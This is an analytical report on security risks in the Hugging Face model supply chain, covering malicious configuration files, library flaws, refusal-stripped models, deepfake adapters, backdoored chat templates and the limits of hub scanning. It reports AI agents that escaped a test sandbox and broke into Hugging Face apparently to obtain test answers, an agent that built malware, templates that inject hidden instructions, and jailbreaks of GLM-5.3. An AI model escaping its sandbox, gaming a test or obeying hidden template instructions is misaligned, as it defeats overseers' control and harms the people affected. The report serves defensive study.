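*A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) searched 150,000 Hugging Face repositories for dangerous configuration files. The search began with simple rules that flagged three kinds of entry.

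| What the entry refers to | Repositories flagged | Share of all repositories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A file on the computer | 13,091 | 8.7 |
| A website | 1,324 | 0.9 |
| Another repository | 35,761 | 23.8 |

The entries that refer to another repository are the most relevant to safeguards. Ding and colleagues warn that an attacker could use such an entry to send users to a tampered model, which might have weaker refusals than the intended model. But these entries are usually harmless. When someone fine-tunes a model and saves the result, the library often records the starting model's name automatically, so a name that differs from the repository's own is normal.

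The researchers then built a detector, ConfigScan, to separate real dangers from false alarms. A language model first summarises the repository's description page, noting what the project is for and whether its example code uses the network or local files. The detector uses this summary to examine the configuration file and list possible vulnerabilities. Another language model scores how convincing each one is and criticises the reasoning, and the detector repeats the analysis until the score stops improving.

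Ding and colleagues ran ConfigScan on 1,000 of the flagged repositories. It classified two as suspicious and cleared the other 998. The researchers then checked the results by hand and agreed with them, though the detector's results may have influenced their judgment. They call the detector highly accurate but give no accuracy percentage. The experiment covered only repositories that the rules had flagged, so it can't provide a complete accuracy figure or show how many dangerous files the method misses.

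The configuration files in the two suspicious repositories referred to unknown repositories. The paper calls these files malicious in one place and a potential risk in another, and it doesn't show that they harmed anyone. The two suspicious repositories have the same name under different accounts, so they may share an origin.

The study is better evidence of how many false alarms simple rules raise than of how common attacks are. If the rate of two in 1,000 holds for all the flagged repositories, about 100 of them are suspicious, but an estimate based on two cases could easily be several times too high or too low. The study didn't test whether any of the models had weaker refusals.

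### Library flaws that bypassed the user's choice

Leaving trust_remote_code off protects a user only if the library enforces the setting. In 2026, security researchers disclosed flaws in two of Hugging Face's libraries that let code run even when it was off.

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading language models. The library copied almost every entry from a downloaded configuration file into its own settings, including one meant only for internal use. The file could use that setting to name a package of fast routines for graphics chips, which the library would download from the Hugging Face hub and run without the user's approval. The user saw no warning, and the model loaded normally.

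Sources differ on which versions were vulnerable. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security gives a narrower range, from 4.56.0 (released in August 2025) up to 5.3.0, and adds that the attack worked only if the user had installed an optional package. The narrower range is more convincing because Pluto Security traced the flaw to the change that introduced it.

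The vulnerable versions had about 232 million downloads in the 27 weeks around that period. This figure greatly overstates the number of people at risk, since automated systems download the same library repeatedly and the optional package had only about 1.7 million downloads. An attacker also had to get the victim to load a hostile model. Pluto Security demonstrated the attack but cites no case of its use against real users.

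Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, nine days after the report. The library now ignores the dangerous entries in configuration files and requires the user's permission before running such packages from outside an official collection. Pluto Security would prefer a list of permitted entries to a list of forbidden ones, because the developers could easily overlook another dangerous entry. That criticism is fair, although the permission check should still help if they miss one.

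Many users were slow to get the fix. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in one line among routine changes, and the public vulnerability record didn't appear until 24 May, 81 days later. Press coverage, such as *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026), followed in June. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

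The other flaws were in diffusers, a library for models that generate images, video and audio. Zaban and Shani, of the security company Zafran, found that the library loaded a model in two stages. The first stage read the configuration, looked for custom code and, if it found any, checked whether the user had allowed it. The second ran any custom code it found in the downloaded files, without repeating the check. Custom code that the first stage missed could therefore run without the user's permission.

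For example, the library requested the configuration first and the other files a moment later. If the publisher changed the repository between the two requests, the library could approve one version and run another. Zaban and Shani measured this gap at about 0.3 seconds, so an attacker couldn't expect to catch a particular user but might catch a few of the many people who download a popular model. Their other finding, and three variants that another researcher reported, did not depend on timing.

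Hugging Face moved the check to the point where the library loads the code, so it now applies to the same files that the library is about to run. This closes all the reported variants. Zaban and Shani date the corrected version, 0.38.0, to 30 April, while Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, gives 1 May. Users had almost three months to update before Zafran published its detailed account on 27 July. For the timing flaw, GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability register, lists a proof-of-concept demonstration but no known attacks.

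Zaban and Shani also describe a related flaw in transformers that affects people who have agreed to run a model's custom code. The publisher could replace the code just after the library reads the configuration, so the user runs different code from what they inspected. The library prints a warning but still runs the new code. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem, but Zaban and Shani mention no fix. Users can avoid it by requesting one exact version of the code, which keeps the files the same but doesn't make them safe.

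All these flaws put the computer that loaded a model at risk. They did not by themselves weaken the model's safeguards, and neither Pluto Security nor Zaban and Shani report that anyone used them to tamper with a model.

### The fake models of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog reported a malware campaign on Hugging Face, summarised in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). A new account had published what looked like a small, fine-tuned Llama model, but instead of weights its files contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. The configuration file pointed to that program, which ran if the user had allowed remote code by turning on trust_remote_code.

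JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had built, uploaded and tested the fake model. The agent first ran the test on its own machine, so the program stole the agent's keys and posted them publicly. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

Five hours after the first upload, the same account published another fake model, which contained no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it, but disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Two were fake models, nine were malformed test repositories, and two were for storing stolen data. The storage repositories were empty, and JFrog found no victims.

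This campaign threatened only computers. The two fake models could not answer requests, so they had no safeguards to weaken. The template attacks found two days later, however, used working models, which followed hidden instructions.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Datasets can also have configuration files, and a hub's servers may process them. Hugging Face does this to show dataset previews on its website, so anyone who uploads a dataset can send files to those servers.

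In July 2026 an intruder used this route to break into Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the break-in to a malicious dataset that made a server run code, partly through a template in the dataset's configuration. The intruder then collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal systems. According to HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), both ways in used the program that loads dataset configurations, but only the second ran code. The first made the server reveal private files.

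OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the intruder was a group of AI agents running its own models in an internal test of their hacking ability. The agents had escaped from their isolated test environment and apparently targeted Hugging Face because it might store the answers to the test. In its later technical report, OpenAI says that the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

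Weakened safeguards contributed to this intrusion. Before the test, OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, to measure what they could do. The intrusion did not itself weaken any safeguards, because the malicious dataset compromised Hugging Face's servers and nobody used it to train a model.

The consequences for users could have been much worse, because an intruder able to alter a popular model on the hub could give thousands of people a version with weaker refusals under the original developer's name. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and confirmed that its published software was clean. The only customer content the agents accessed was a set of test solutions in five datasets, according to excerpts from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of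 the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

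## Models and adapters published with safeguards removed

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Attackers sometimes use such labels to trick people into downloading malware, but the models researchers have tested mostly worked as advertised.

### Counts and growth

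Counts of these models differ because researchers search in different ways. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, counted 8,608 repositories whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". This count may be too high because the search words also included "roleplay", and a roleplay model may still have its refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found about 11,000 models by also following the links between models and datasets. A model trained on data stripped of refusals probably refuses little, even if its label doesn't mention this.

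*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) at the firm 10a Labs, gives the most detailed breakdown. It reports 12,360 repositories published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026.

| Kind of repository | Number | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original models with refusals removed | 3,471 | 28.1 |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 | 66.1 |
| Merges | 547 | 4.4 |
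| Datasets for removing refusals | 178 | 1.4 |

Two-thirds of the repositories only repackage a model that someone else already altered, so the total greatly overstates the number of different models. The breakdown has no category for adapters, so their share is unknown. An AI model sorted the repositories, and nobody checked the results against human judgments, so all four figures are approximate.

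Growth accelerated in November 2025, when a new tool made removing refusals much easier. Publishers added about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months and about 338 a month afterwards. The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, which leaves roughly 150 a month from other or unidentified methods, still well above the earlier rate. The NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026) reports similar growth in models altered by one popular method. Hugging Face listed about 600 in 2024 and more than 6,000 in May 2026.

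Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. Garcia and colleagues conclude that action against a few such accounts would affect supply more than action against the makers of the originals, because each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average. But one publisher's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while other publishers' originals averaged about two. Some originals may therefore have no copies, and deleting those could still work. One of the three accounts, which had published 936 compressed copies, has since disappeared from the hub along with its models, but Garcia and colleagues say that further copies of these continue to circulate.

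### Downloads and uses

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models on requests such as writing election disinformation or giving instructions for crimes. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as those with 70 billion, so a user doesn't need a large computer to run a model that rarely refuses.

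The top 5% of publishers received more than 60% of downloads. More than half of the repositories used GGUF, a format for home computers, but uncompressed models had the most downloads. This may be partly because people who make compressed copies have to download the uncompressed model first. Some repositories have no public download figures.

It is harder to establish how people use the models, since they run them on their own machines. Garcia and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 public applications that use or recommend a model without refusals. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots, and 16% were cybersecurity tools. The AI classifier labelled 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. An application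 on GitHub may have no users, and a criminal's private software wouldn't appear there, so these shares are a better measure of published code than of actual use.

Evidence of harm from text models is mostly anecdotal. WYSU relays a report that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, is more worried about the cheerful encouragement models give a violent user than about the information they provide.

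### GLM-5.3

Most altered models are probably too weak to do much that a search engine can't. About 41% of the repositories that Garcia and colleagues found contain models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. But GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is capable enough to find software flaws and build working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system).

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability. In one test, the models had to build a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Vonk's summary in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026). In a second test, with 100 tasks based on open-source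 projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. Both gaps could be due to chance. GLM-5.3's predecessor had scored zero on the second test.

An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

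Anthropic measured GLM-5.3's compliance with harmful requests separately from its ability to carry them out. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that after the researchers removed its restrictions, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in a set of tests.

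The original release of GLM-5.3 already had weak safeguards, so an altered copy that complies with every request mainly saves an attacker the trouble of getting around refusals. The same alteration would matter more in an equally capable model that reliably refused.

Anthropic sells access to hosted models and competes with Zhipu, so a warning about open weights suits its business. But Fasano and colleagues also cite the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. They acknowledge that defenders can benefit from its cybersecurity abilities too.

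Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October 2026, more than a month after Zhipu released the weights. According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and an attack could easily go unattributed because an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no record with its developer.

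### Adapters that imitate real people

Image adapters can add a particular person's appearance to a base model that lacks it, whereas removing refusals from a text model adds no new knowledge. People use these adapters to make deepfakes, realistic fake images that are often sexual and made without the person's consent.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models that imitate identifiable people, many of them LoRA adapters. Most were on Civitai, a hub for image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96% of the models, and targets ranged from world-famous people to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the models' descriptions signalled that they were meant for making sexual images, but the researchers worked from published descriptions and download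 counts, so they couldn't say how many such images people had made.

Civitai banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment processors. Its users had some warning, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they organised to save more than 5,000 of the models by copying them to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number in the Oxford study, so the ban may still have made such models harder to find, though the two counts don't cover exactly the same models.

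Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, demonstrations that run in a web browser. In *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, Stan (2026) reports that the watchdog AI Forensics gave nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a plain request to undress her. Seven did so. In *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics classed 73% of the monitored requests as sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise someone. It found that 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3% of the audited Spaces showed any sign of checking their output.

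These were general editing tools, not adapters for particular people, but they matter to the dispute over hosting because a Space runs online. Its operator can filter requests and images like the operator of any other hosted service, so the argument that nobody can control a model after people download it doesn't apply.

Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter *Transformer* reported that Hugging Face hosted "nudification" tools aimed at senior US political figures. A month later, in a letter of 30 July, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked what, if anything, Hugging Face was doing to protect women and children (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

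### The dispute over hosting

Security experts object mainly to how widely altered models are distributed. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that doing so is very different from making altered models freely available to everyone. George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, calls such models "certainly problematic" because they give people advanced abilities whatever their intentions.

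How much danger hosting adds probably depends on the model. Tools can remove a small model's refusals in a few minutes on a cheap laptop, so downloading an altered copy saves little effort. Vonk puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200, but once one person has paid that and uploaded the result, others can download it without paying that cost again. None of these sources measures how many of the people who misuse a hosted model would not have altered one themselves, and the security case for removing such models depends heavily on that number.

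Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for removing safeguards, calls refusals censorship. Weidmann told NPR that AI models are tools for finding and processing information, much like search engines, and that a handful of companies shouldn't decide which answers are acceptable. Weidmann also argues that keeping unrestricted models from the public would entrench the power of those who still had them. The comparison with a search engine works reasonably well for a chatbot that answers questions, but less well for a model that can build an exploit by itself.

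Others want such models for practical reasons. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says they help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals, and Hunter says police could use them to simulate terrorist plots. During the July intrusion, the guardrails on American models hindered Hugging Face's defence, and it turned to Chinese open models instead, according to Forlini (2026). That episode is a good argument for giving defenders models that refuse less, but it doesn't show that they need models with every refusal removed, or that everyone else should have them.

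A hub could offer such models only to approved researchers. This might satisfy Schwartz and Hunter, but it would not answer Weidmann's complaint that a few people would decide who gets access. Andy Arditi, whose research on refusals underlies many of the altered models, told Stokel-Walker about feeling "a bit torn".

### Written policy and enforcement

Hugging Face has no general ban on models without refusals. Its content policy, which ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* reproduces in part, prohibits content designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It also restricts sexual content made without explicit consent, and any sexual content involving minors. The company reserves the right to moderate other material, with consent as "a core value". It says in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that it considers where a file came from, how its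 developers handle it and how people have used it.

GitHub's rules on deepfakes are similar but more explicit about marketing. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy bars projects that encourage or suggest making sexual images of people without their consent, and lists a project's configuration and marketing among the factors reviewers may consider.

The same altered model can help a novelist or a fraudster, so it makes sense to judge a model by its purpose, but the publisher's description is often the only evidence of that purpose. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its publisher had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. Another altered GLM-5.3 from the same publisher stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The publisher says this second model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

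Those two decisions are consistent with a rule based on a model's stated purpose. However, Hugging Face was still hosting a version from another publisher, who described it as built for offensive cybersecurity and said it had produced working ransomware in tests. The company did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not others. It hosts millions of models and may not have reviewed the others.

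Hugging Face has enforced its rules inconsistently before. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company removed models that imitated the Chinese president's singing voice but kept equivalent models of Joe Biden. A co-founder had justified one removal partly by citing the hub's rule against impersonating people without their consent, which seems to cover both presidents.

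The reporting process may also discourage some complaints. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. A woman who finds an adapter made to produce sexual images of her might not report it for fear of drawing attention to it.

### When the label is accurate

Malware scans and provenance records protect users from deception, so they help little when a publisher says that a model has no refusals and the user wants such a model. A malware scan should find nothing in a file changed only to make the model answer more requests. A perfect provenance record would show who altered the model and what they started from, but the publisher may already have stated both on the model's page.

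The people at risk are usually third parties rather than those who download the file, such as a company whose network an attacker breaks into or a person whose face appears in a deepfake. They have no chance to inspect the model beforehand. Protecting them requires a decision about what a hub should host and for whom, which can't be made with a technical check.

Accurate labels still have some value, because they warn people who are choosing what to merge or what to build a product on. But if a hub removes models marketed for hacking and keeps similar ones with vaguer descriptions, publishers can avoid removal by writing less about what their models do. Later users would then find it harder to tell that a model had lost its safeguards.

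## What model hubs scan for and what they miss

Hugging Face scans every uploaded file, mainly for malicious code and leaked passwords. None of its documented checks examines the instructions in a chat template or tests whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. A file that weakens safeguards can therefore pass every scan even when each scanner works as designed.

### From upload to warning

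Publishers upload files in commits, which are saved sets of changes to a repository. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, each commit triggers a scan with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. Antivirus programs compare files with signatures (patterns taken from known malware), so they work best against malware that someone has already identified. The result appears as a badge beside the file, usually within a few minutes. If a file has no badge, its scan may be pending or may have failed.

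The next check looks for dangerous pickle files. A harmful pickle file usually has to import a Python function that can run other code. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the hub reads the file's instructions without running them, lists the imports and highlights any that look suspicious. Ordinary weights need few imports, so one that can start another program stands out. Hugging Face warns that the scan is not foolproof and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis. Cisco reports that, through its collaboration with Hugging Face, ClamAV can now detect malicious code in common model formats, including pickle. The statement in *Pickle Scanning* that ClamAV doesn't cover pickle attacks therefore seems to be out of date.

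Hugging Face also runs TruffleHog, a program that searches for passwords and access keys left in files by mistake. According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, the program tries each key on the service it belongs to, and the uploader gets an email if the key works. This mainly protects the uploader, but it can also protect people who download models, because a thief with the right key could replace a model under its maker's name.

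Many working keys are still public. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 of them in 6,003 public datasets. Ayrey's company makes TruffleHog, so the program can evidently recognise these keys. Some owners may have ignored or turned off the emails, and some files may be older than the check.

Outside companies provide further scans. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, looks for attacks in pickle files, Keras files (another model format that can contain code) and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in a model file, because such code is often harmless, according to a separate Hugging Face page with the same title. Since October 2025 the hub has also shown results from VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. When it announced this, VirusTotal (2025) listed data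 poisoning and hidden backdoors among the risks to AI users, but the tools it described analyse code and file formats.

If a scan marks any file as unsafe, the repository displays a warning and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file. The documentation doesn't mention blocking downloads, and a reply in the company's forum thread *About unsafe file on hugging face* calls the label just a warning. Hugging Face can disable a whole repository, as it did in the November 2026 campaigns, but it doesn't say that a scan triggers this automatically.

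People who download models with a program may never see the warning. Protect AI found some years ago that the hub displayed its banners inconsistently and that loading a flagged model from code produced no warning, though this may have changed. A reply in the forum thread *Is there any way to get model scan results* points to an option that lets programs retrieve the scan results with the list of files. A company could use this option to refuse flagged files automatically. Protect AI also sells automatic blocking to Guardian customers.

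### Which artifacts the checks cover

The table compares the secondary artifacts with the documented checks. It omits the search for leaked keys because that check has no bearing on how a model behaves. The last column shows whether each artifact affects safeguards through code that runs on the computer or through meaning, which here covers anything that changes what the model reads, learns or answers.

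| Artifact | Antivirus | Pickle scan | Outside scanners | What a reviewer would need to know | Code or meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights or adapter in pickle | Known malware, some hostile code | Suspicious imports | Hostile code | Do the weights suppress refusals or hold a backdoor? | Meaning |
| Weights or adapter in safetensors | Known malware | Does not apply | Known malware | Do the weights suppress refusals or hold a backdoor? | Meaning |
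| Chat template | Known malware | Does not apply | Known malware | Does the template give the model hidden instructions? | Meaning |
| Tokenizer | Known malware | Does not apply | Known malware | Does it split text as the developer intended? | Meaning |
| Configuration file | Known malware | Does not apply | Known malware | Does it load custom code or make refusals less reliable? | Both |
| Custom Python code | Known malware | Does not apply | Known malware | What does the code do to the computer and to the model's answers? | Both |
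| Merge recipe | Known malware | Does not apply | Known malware | Do the ingredients and the merged model refuse? | Meaning |
| Calibration or distillation data | Known malware | Only for pickle files | Known malware | How will the data change a model? | Meaning |

A pickle file can contain both malicious code and harmful model weights. Scanners can identify code that would run when a program opens the file, but they can't detect harmful behavior encoded in billions of weights. The adapter detectors described earlier try to find backdoors in weights, but each needs a baseline for the specific base model.

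A hub could test refusals directly by running the models. Kadadekar needed about one GPU-hour per version for small models. At that rate, one test for each of Hugging Face's 226,310 GGUF repositories would take about nine and a half days on 1,000 GPUs. A full scan would take much longer, because a typical repository holds about ten files and many models are larger. The tests would help users who want to know whether compression or merging has weakened a model's refusals, but they would probably miss a backdoor. The hub would also need a policy for models advertised as having no refusals, since these would fail the test but match their descriptions.

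### The altered templates that passed

Fogel and colleagues (2026) uploaded several GGUF models with backdoored chat templates to Hugging Face to see whether the hub would detect them. They report that no automated scan raised a warning. The scans included an antivirus check, a search for unsafe pickle code, and the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. As evidence, they published a screenshot of the completed scan for one Phi-4 family model. They removed all the models from the hub afterwards.

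The test doesn't give a rate of missed attacks, since the researchers don't say how many models they uploaded. But more uploads probably wouldn't have changed the result, because a chat template is plain text and none of the scanners was designed to evaluate the instructions in it. Fogel and colleagues don't blame any individual tool.

Hugging Face rejected the researchers' report of the problem in June 2025, calling it an issue with how the site displays templates, and said it would consider the issue in future versions. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio had committed to a fix when the researchers wrote their paper.

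Hugging Face had a point, because templates are supposed to add text and the backdoor doesn't compromise the hub. But Hugging Face already scans for malicious pickle files, which also harm the people who download them rather than the hub. The same reasoning would justify scanning for malicious templates, if the hub could do it without too many false alarms.

### Searching templates for hidden instructions

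Fogel and colleagues suggest looking for templates that go through the conversation, check the user's message for particular words and then add an instruction to the system message, as a template with a backdoor does. Each step can be legitimate by itself, but the combination is unusual, especially if the added text claims special authority or contains a web address.

The researchers say such rules would have flagged both poisoned files they considered. This is a weak test because they made the files themselves. They didn't measure how many ordinary templates the rules would flag, and they acknowledge that a skilled attacker could disguise the pattern. The rules also need to cover templates that add an instruction to every conversation, whatever the user writes. Düzgün describes this behaviour in the models that carried the Windows trojan in November 2026.

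Another option is to compare each template with the original developer's version. An added block of instructions would stand out in a line-by-line comparison, so this works well for a company checking one model. Across a whole hub, it would also flag all the legitimate edits that organisations make, such as adding their own system message.

Hugging Face has already scanned templates for a different danger. In May 2024, after researchers disclosed that one program for running GGUF models let templates execute code, the company checked more than 116,000 models. Hugging Face's *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024) reports that about 46,000 of them had a template. The staff ran the templates in an isolated environment and also searched them for suspicious text. The search flagged about 70 models, but closer inspection found no threat in them. The only dangerous model was one a researcher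 had made to demonstrate the flaw.

This shows that Hugging Face can read the templates on its hub without much difficulty. But the 2024 scan looked for templates that run code, so it would not have caught the later attacks. *Announcing Experimental Malware Scanning for the Hugging Face Ecosystem* (Jiang, 2025) introduces an independent scanner from the security company Socket that has a similar limit. It checks the metadata in GGUF files for attacks that execute code, but Jiang doesn't mention a check for hidden instructions to the model.

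*Canary*, an undated project page by an unnamed developer, describes a tool that analyses a template's structure without running it. The tool looks, among other things, for instructions that appear only when the user writes certain words. In a scan of about 185,000 GGUF models, it identified 24 templates as malicious. Twenty of these could run code in a vulnerable program, and the other four could only change what the model said. One of the four inserted a link and told the model to conceal why.

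According to the page, none of the 24 cases was a false positive, but it doesn't explain who checked them. It also describes the tool's findings as reasons for review, not verdicts. It gives no evidence that anyone used these templates against real users, and the example with the link may have been an experiment, since it comes from a repository with "test" in its name. Still, the results suggest that a scanner can find some hostile instructions across an entire hub without producing too many results to review.

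### Alerts, false alarms and misses

By 1 April 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*. It had flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, or about seven per model. If each flagged model has its own repository, just under 4% of the repositories contain one.

Most of these alerts are probably not attacks. The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) repeats Protect AI's figures and adds that JFrog found more than 100 models capable of running arbitrary code. The two companies used different methods, so we can't calculate an error rate from the gap between their counts. But the gap gives little support to the article's claim that the repositories are "comprehensively compromised".

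According to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, Hugging Face labels some harmless models "dangerous" and fails to label some malicious ones. To reduce these errors, JFrog's scanner first identifies models that run code when they load, then analyses the code to determine whether it is malicious.

The Next Web reports that JFrog's integration eliminated 96% of false positives in detecting malicious models. A large improvement is plausible, because code in a model file is often legitimate and the second step is meant to recognise legitimate code. But the article doesn't specify which set of alerts JFrog used for the comparison or how often its scanner wrongly clears a hostile file. JFrog also has a commercial interest in the result. When it announced its partnership with the hub, it complained that the existing scanners still produced many false alarms.

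False alarms take up publishers' time and can drive away users. In *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, another thread on Hugging Face's forum, a publisher asks how to contest an unsafe warning on a model that rates the severity of software flaws. The person who replies can only guess at the procedure, and points to the general advice to email the company.

The scanners have also missed hostile files. In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models with malicious code that Hugging Face had not flagged. heise online's *Hugging Face* says that Protect AI's scanner and ClamAV had found no problem, and that the file examined looked like a test of a new attack method. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that Hugging Face removed the models quickly. Later that year, Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file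 scanner* described another malicious test file that the hub's scanners failed to detect.

These cases show that hub scanners miss some malicious files, but not how often. Calculating a miss rate would require knowing how many malicious files the hub contains, including those nobody has found.

### Five malicious repositories among 226,310

Attacks are so rare that even an accurate scanner would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a new scanner can detect all five of the malicious GGUF repositories that Düzgün found, but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 226,305, which were all harmless if Düzgün missed none. The scanner would raise

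226,305 × 0.01 ≈ 2,263

false alarms, along with five correct ones.

In general, if a hub has M malicious repositories and B harmless ones, the share of alarms that are correct is

dM / (dM + fB)

where d is the share of malicious repositories that the scanner detects and f is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The table applies this formula to the five malicious repositories, with d at 100%.

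| False-alarm rate (%) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,263 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 226 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 18 |

At 15 minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 566 hours, or 14 weeks of full-time work, to examine the 2,263 harmless repositories. Most reviewers would probably start to expect false alarms and might then dismiss a real one. Publishers would also have to deal with thousands of undeserved warnings.

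A second stage of analysis could reduce the false alarms to a manageable number. If it removed 96% of them, as reported for JFrog, about 91 would remain, although JFrog's figure concerns hostile code and might not apply to hidden instructions. Hugging Face's text search in 2024 did about as well in one step, wrongly flagging about 0.06% of the models. At that rate, it would raise roughly 137 false alarms among today's GGUF repositories.

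For at least half of its alarms to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one in 45,000 harmless repositories. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing it on about 136,000 harmless repositories with no false alarms. Tests on a few hundred files, like those for the adapter detectors, are too small to show that a scanner is ready for a whole hub.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how many attacks exist. If 50 repositories were malicious instead of five and the scanner found them all, about 2.2% of its alarms would be correct at a 1% false-alarm rate. Reviewers would still have to examine more than 2,200 harmless repositories.

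### Reviewing each template once

Most GGUF models share a template with many others, so a hub doesn't need to review every repository separately. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates, an average of one for every 58 GGUF repositories. The hub can compute a digital fingerprint of each template and group exact matches, so that a reviewer's decision about one template applies to every copy.

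If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the distinct templates, a reviewer would have about 31 to examine. The false-positive rate could be higher for distinct templates than for repositories, because the most common templates are probably harmless and the unusual ones look more suspicious. But even at 5%, there would be only 157. Once a template has passed review, the hub doesn't need to examine it again when someone uploads a new model that uses it.

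Grouping also made Splunk's survey manageable, leaving Hodgkinson only about 50 templates to inspect. The matches have to be exact, though, because a method that groups nearly identical templates could put a backdoored version in with the harmless original, and the reviewer might never see the backdoored one. The backdoors made by Fogel and colleagues add fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds.

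Reading the templates requires little data. According to Faisal, the hub's GGUF repositories held 2.56 petabytes of weights in November. Reading 20 MB from one file per repository, about as much as Hodgkinson's scanner needed, would come to around 4.5 terabytes, less than 0.2% of the total. Hodgkinson also cut the processing time per repository from up to two minutes to about ten seconds by rewriting the scanner in a faster programming language.

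Grouping doesn't work as well for altered weights. Two adapters trained on the same data can have different numbers throughout, so a decision about one may not apply to the other. Grouping can still save work on exact copies of a weight file.

### After the November 2026 attacks

None of the reports on the attacks mentions a new check for chat templates. In July 2026, the list of security pages that included Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* also covered pickle files, leaked secrets, Protect AI and JFrog, but had no page on chat templates.

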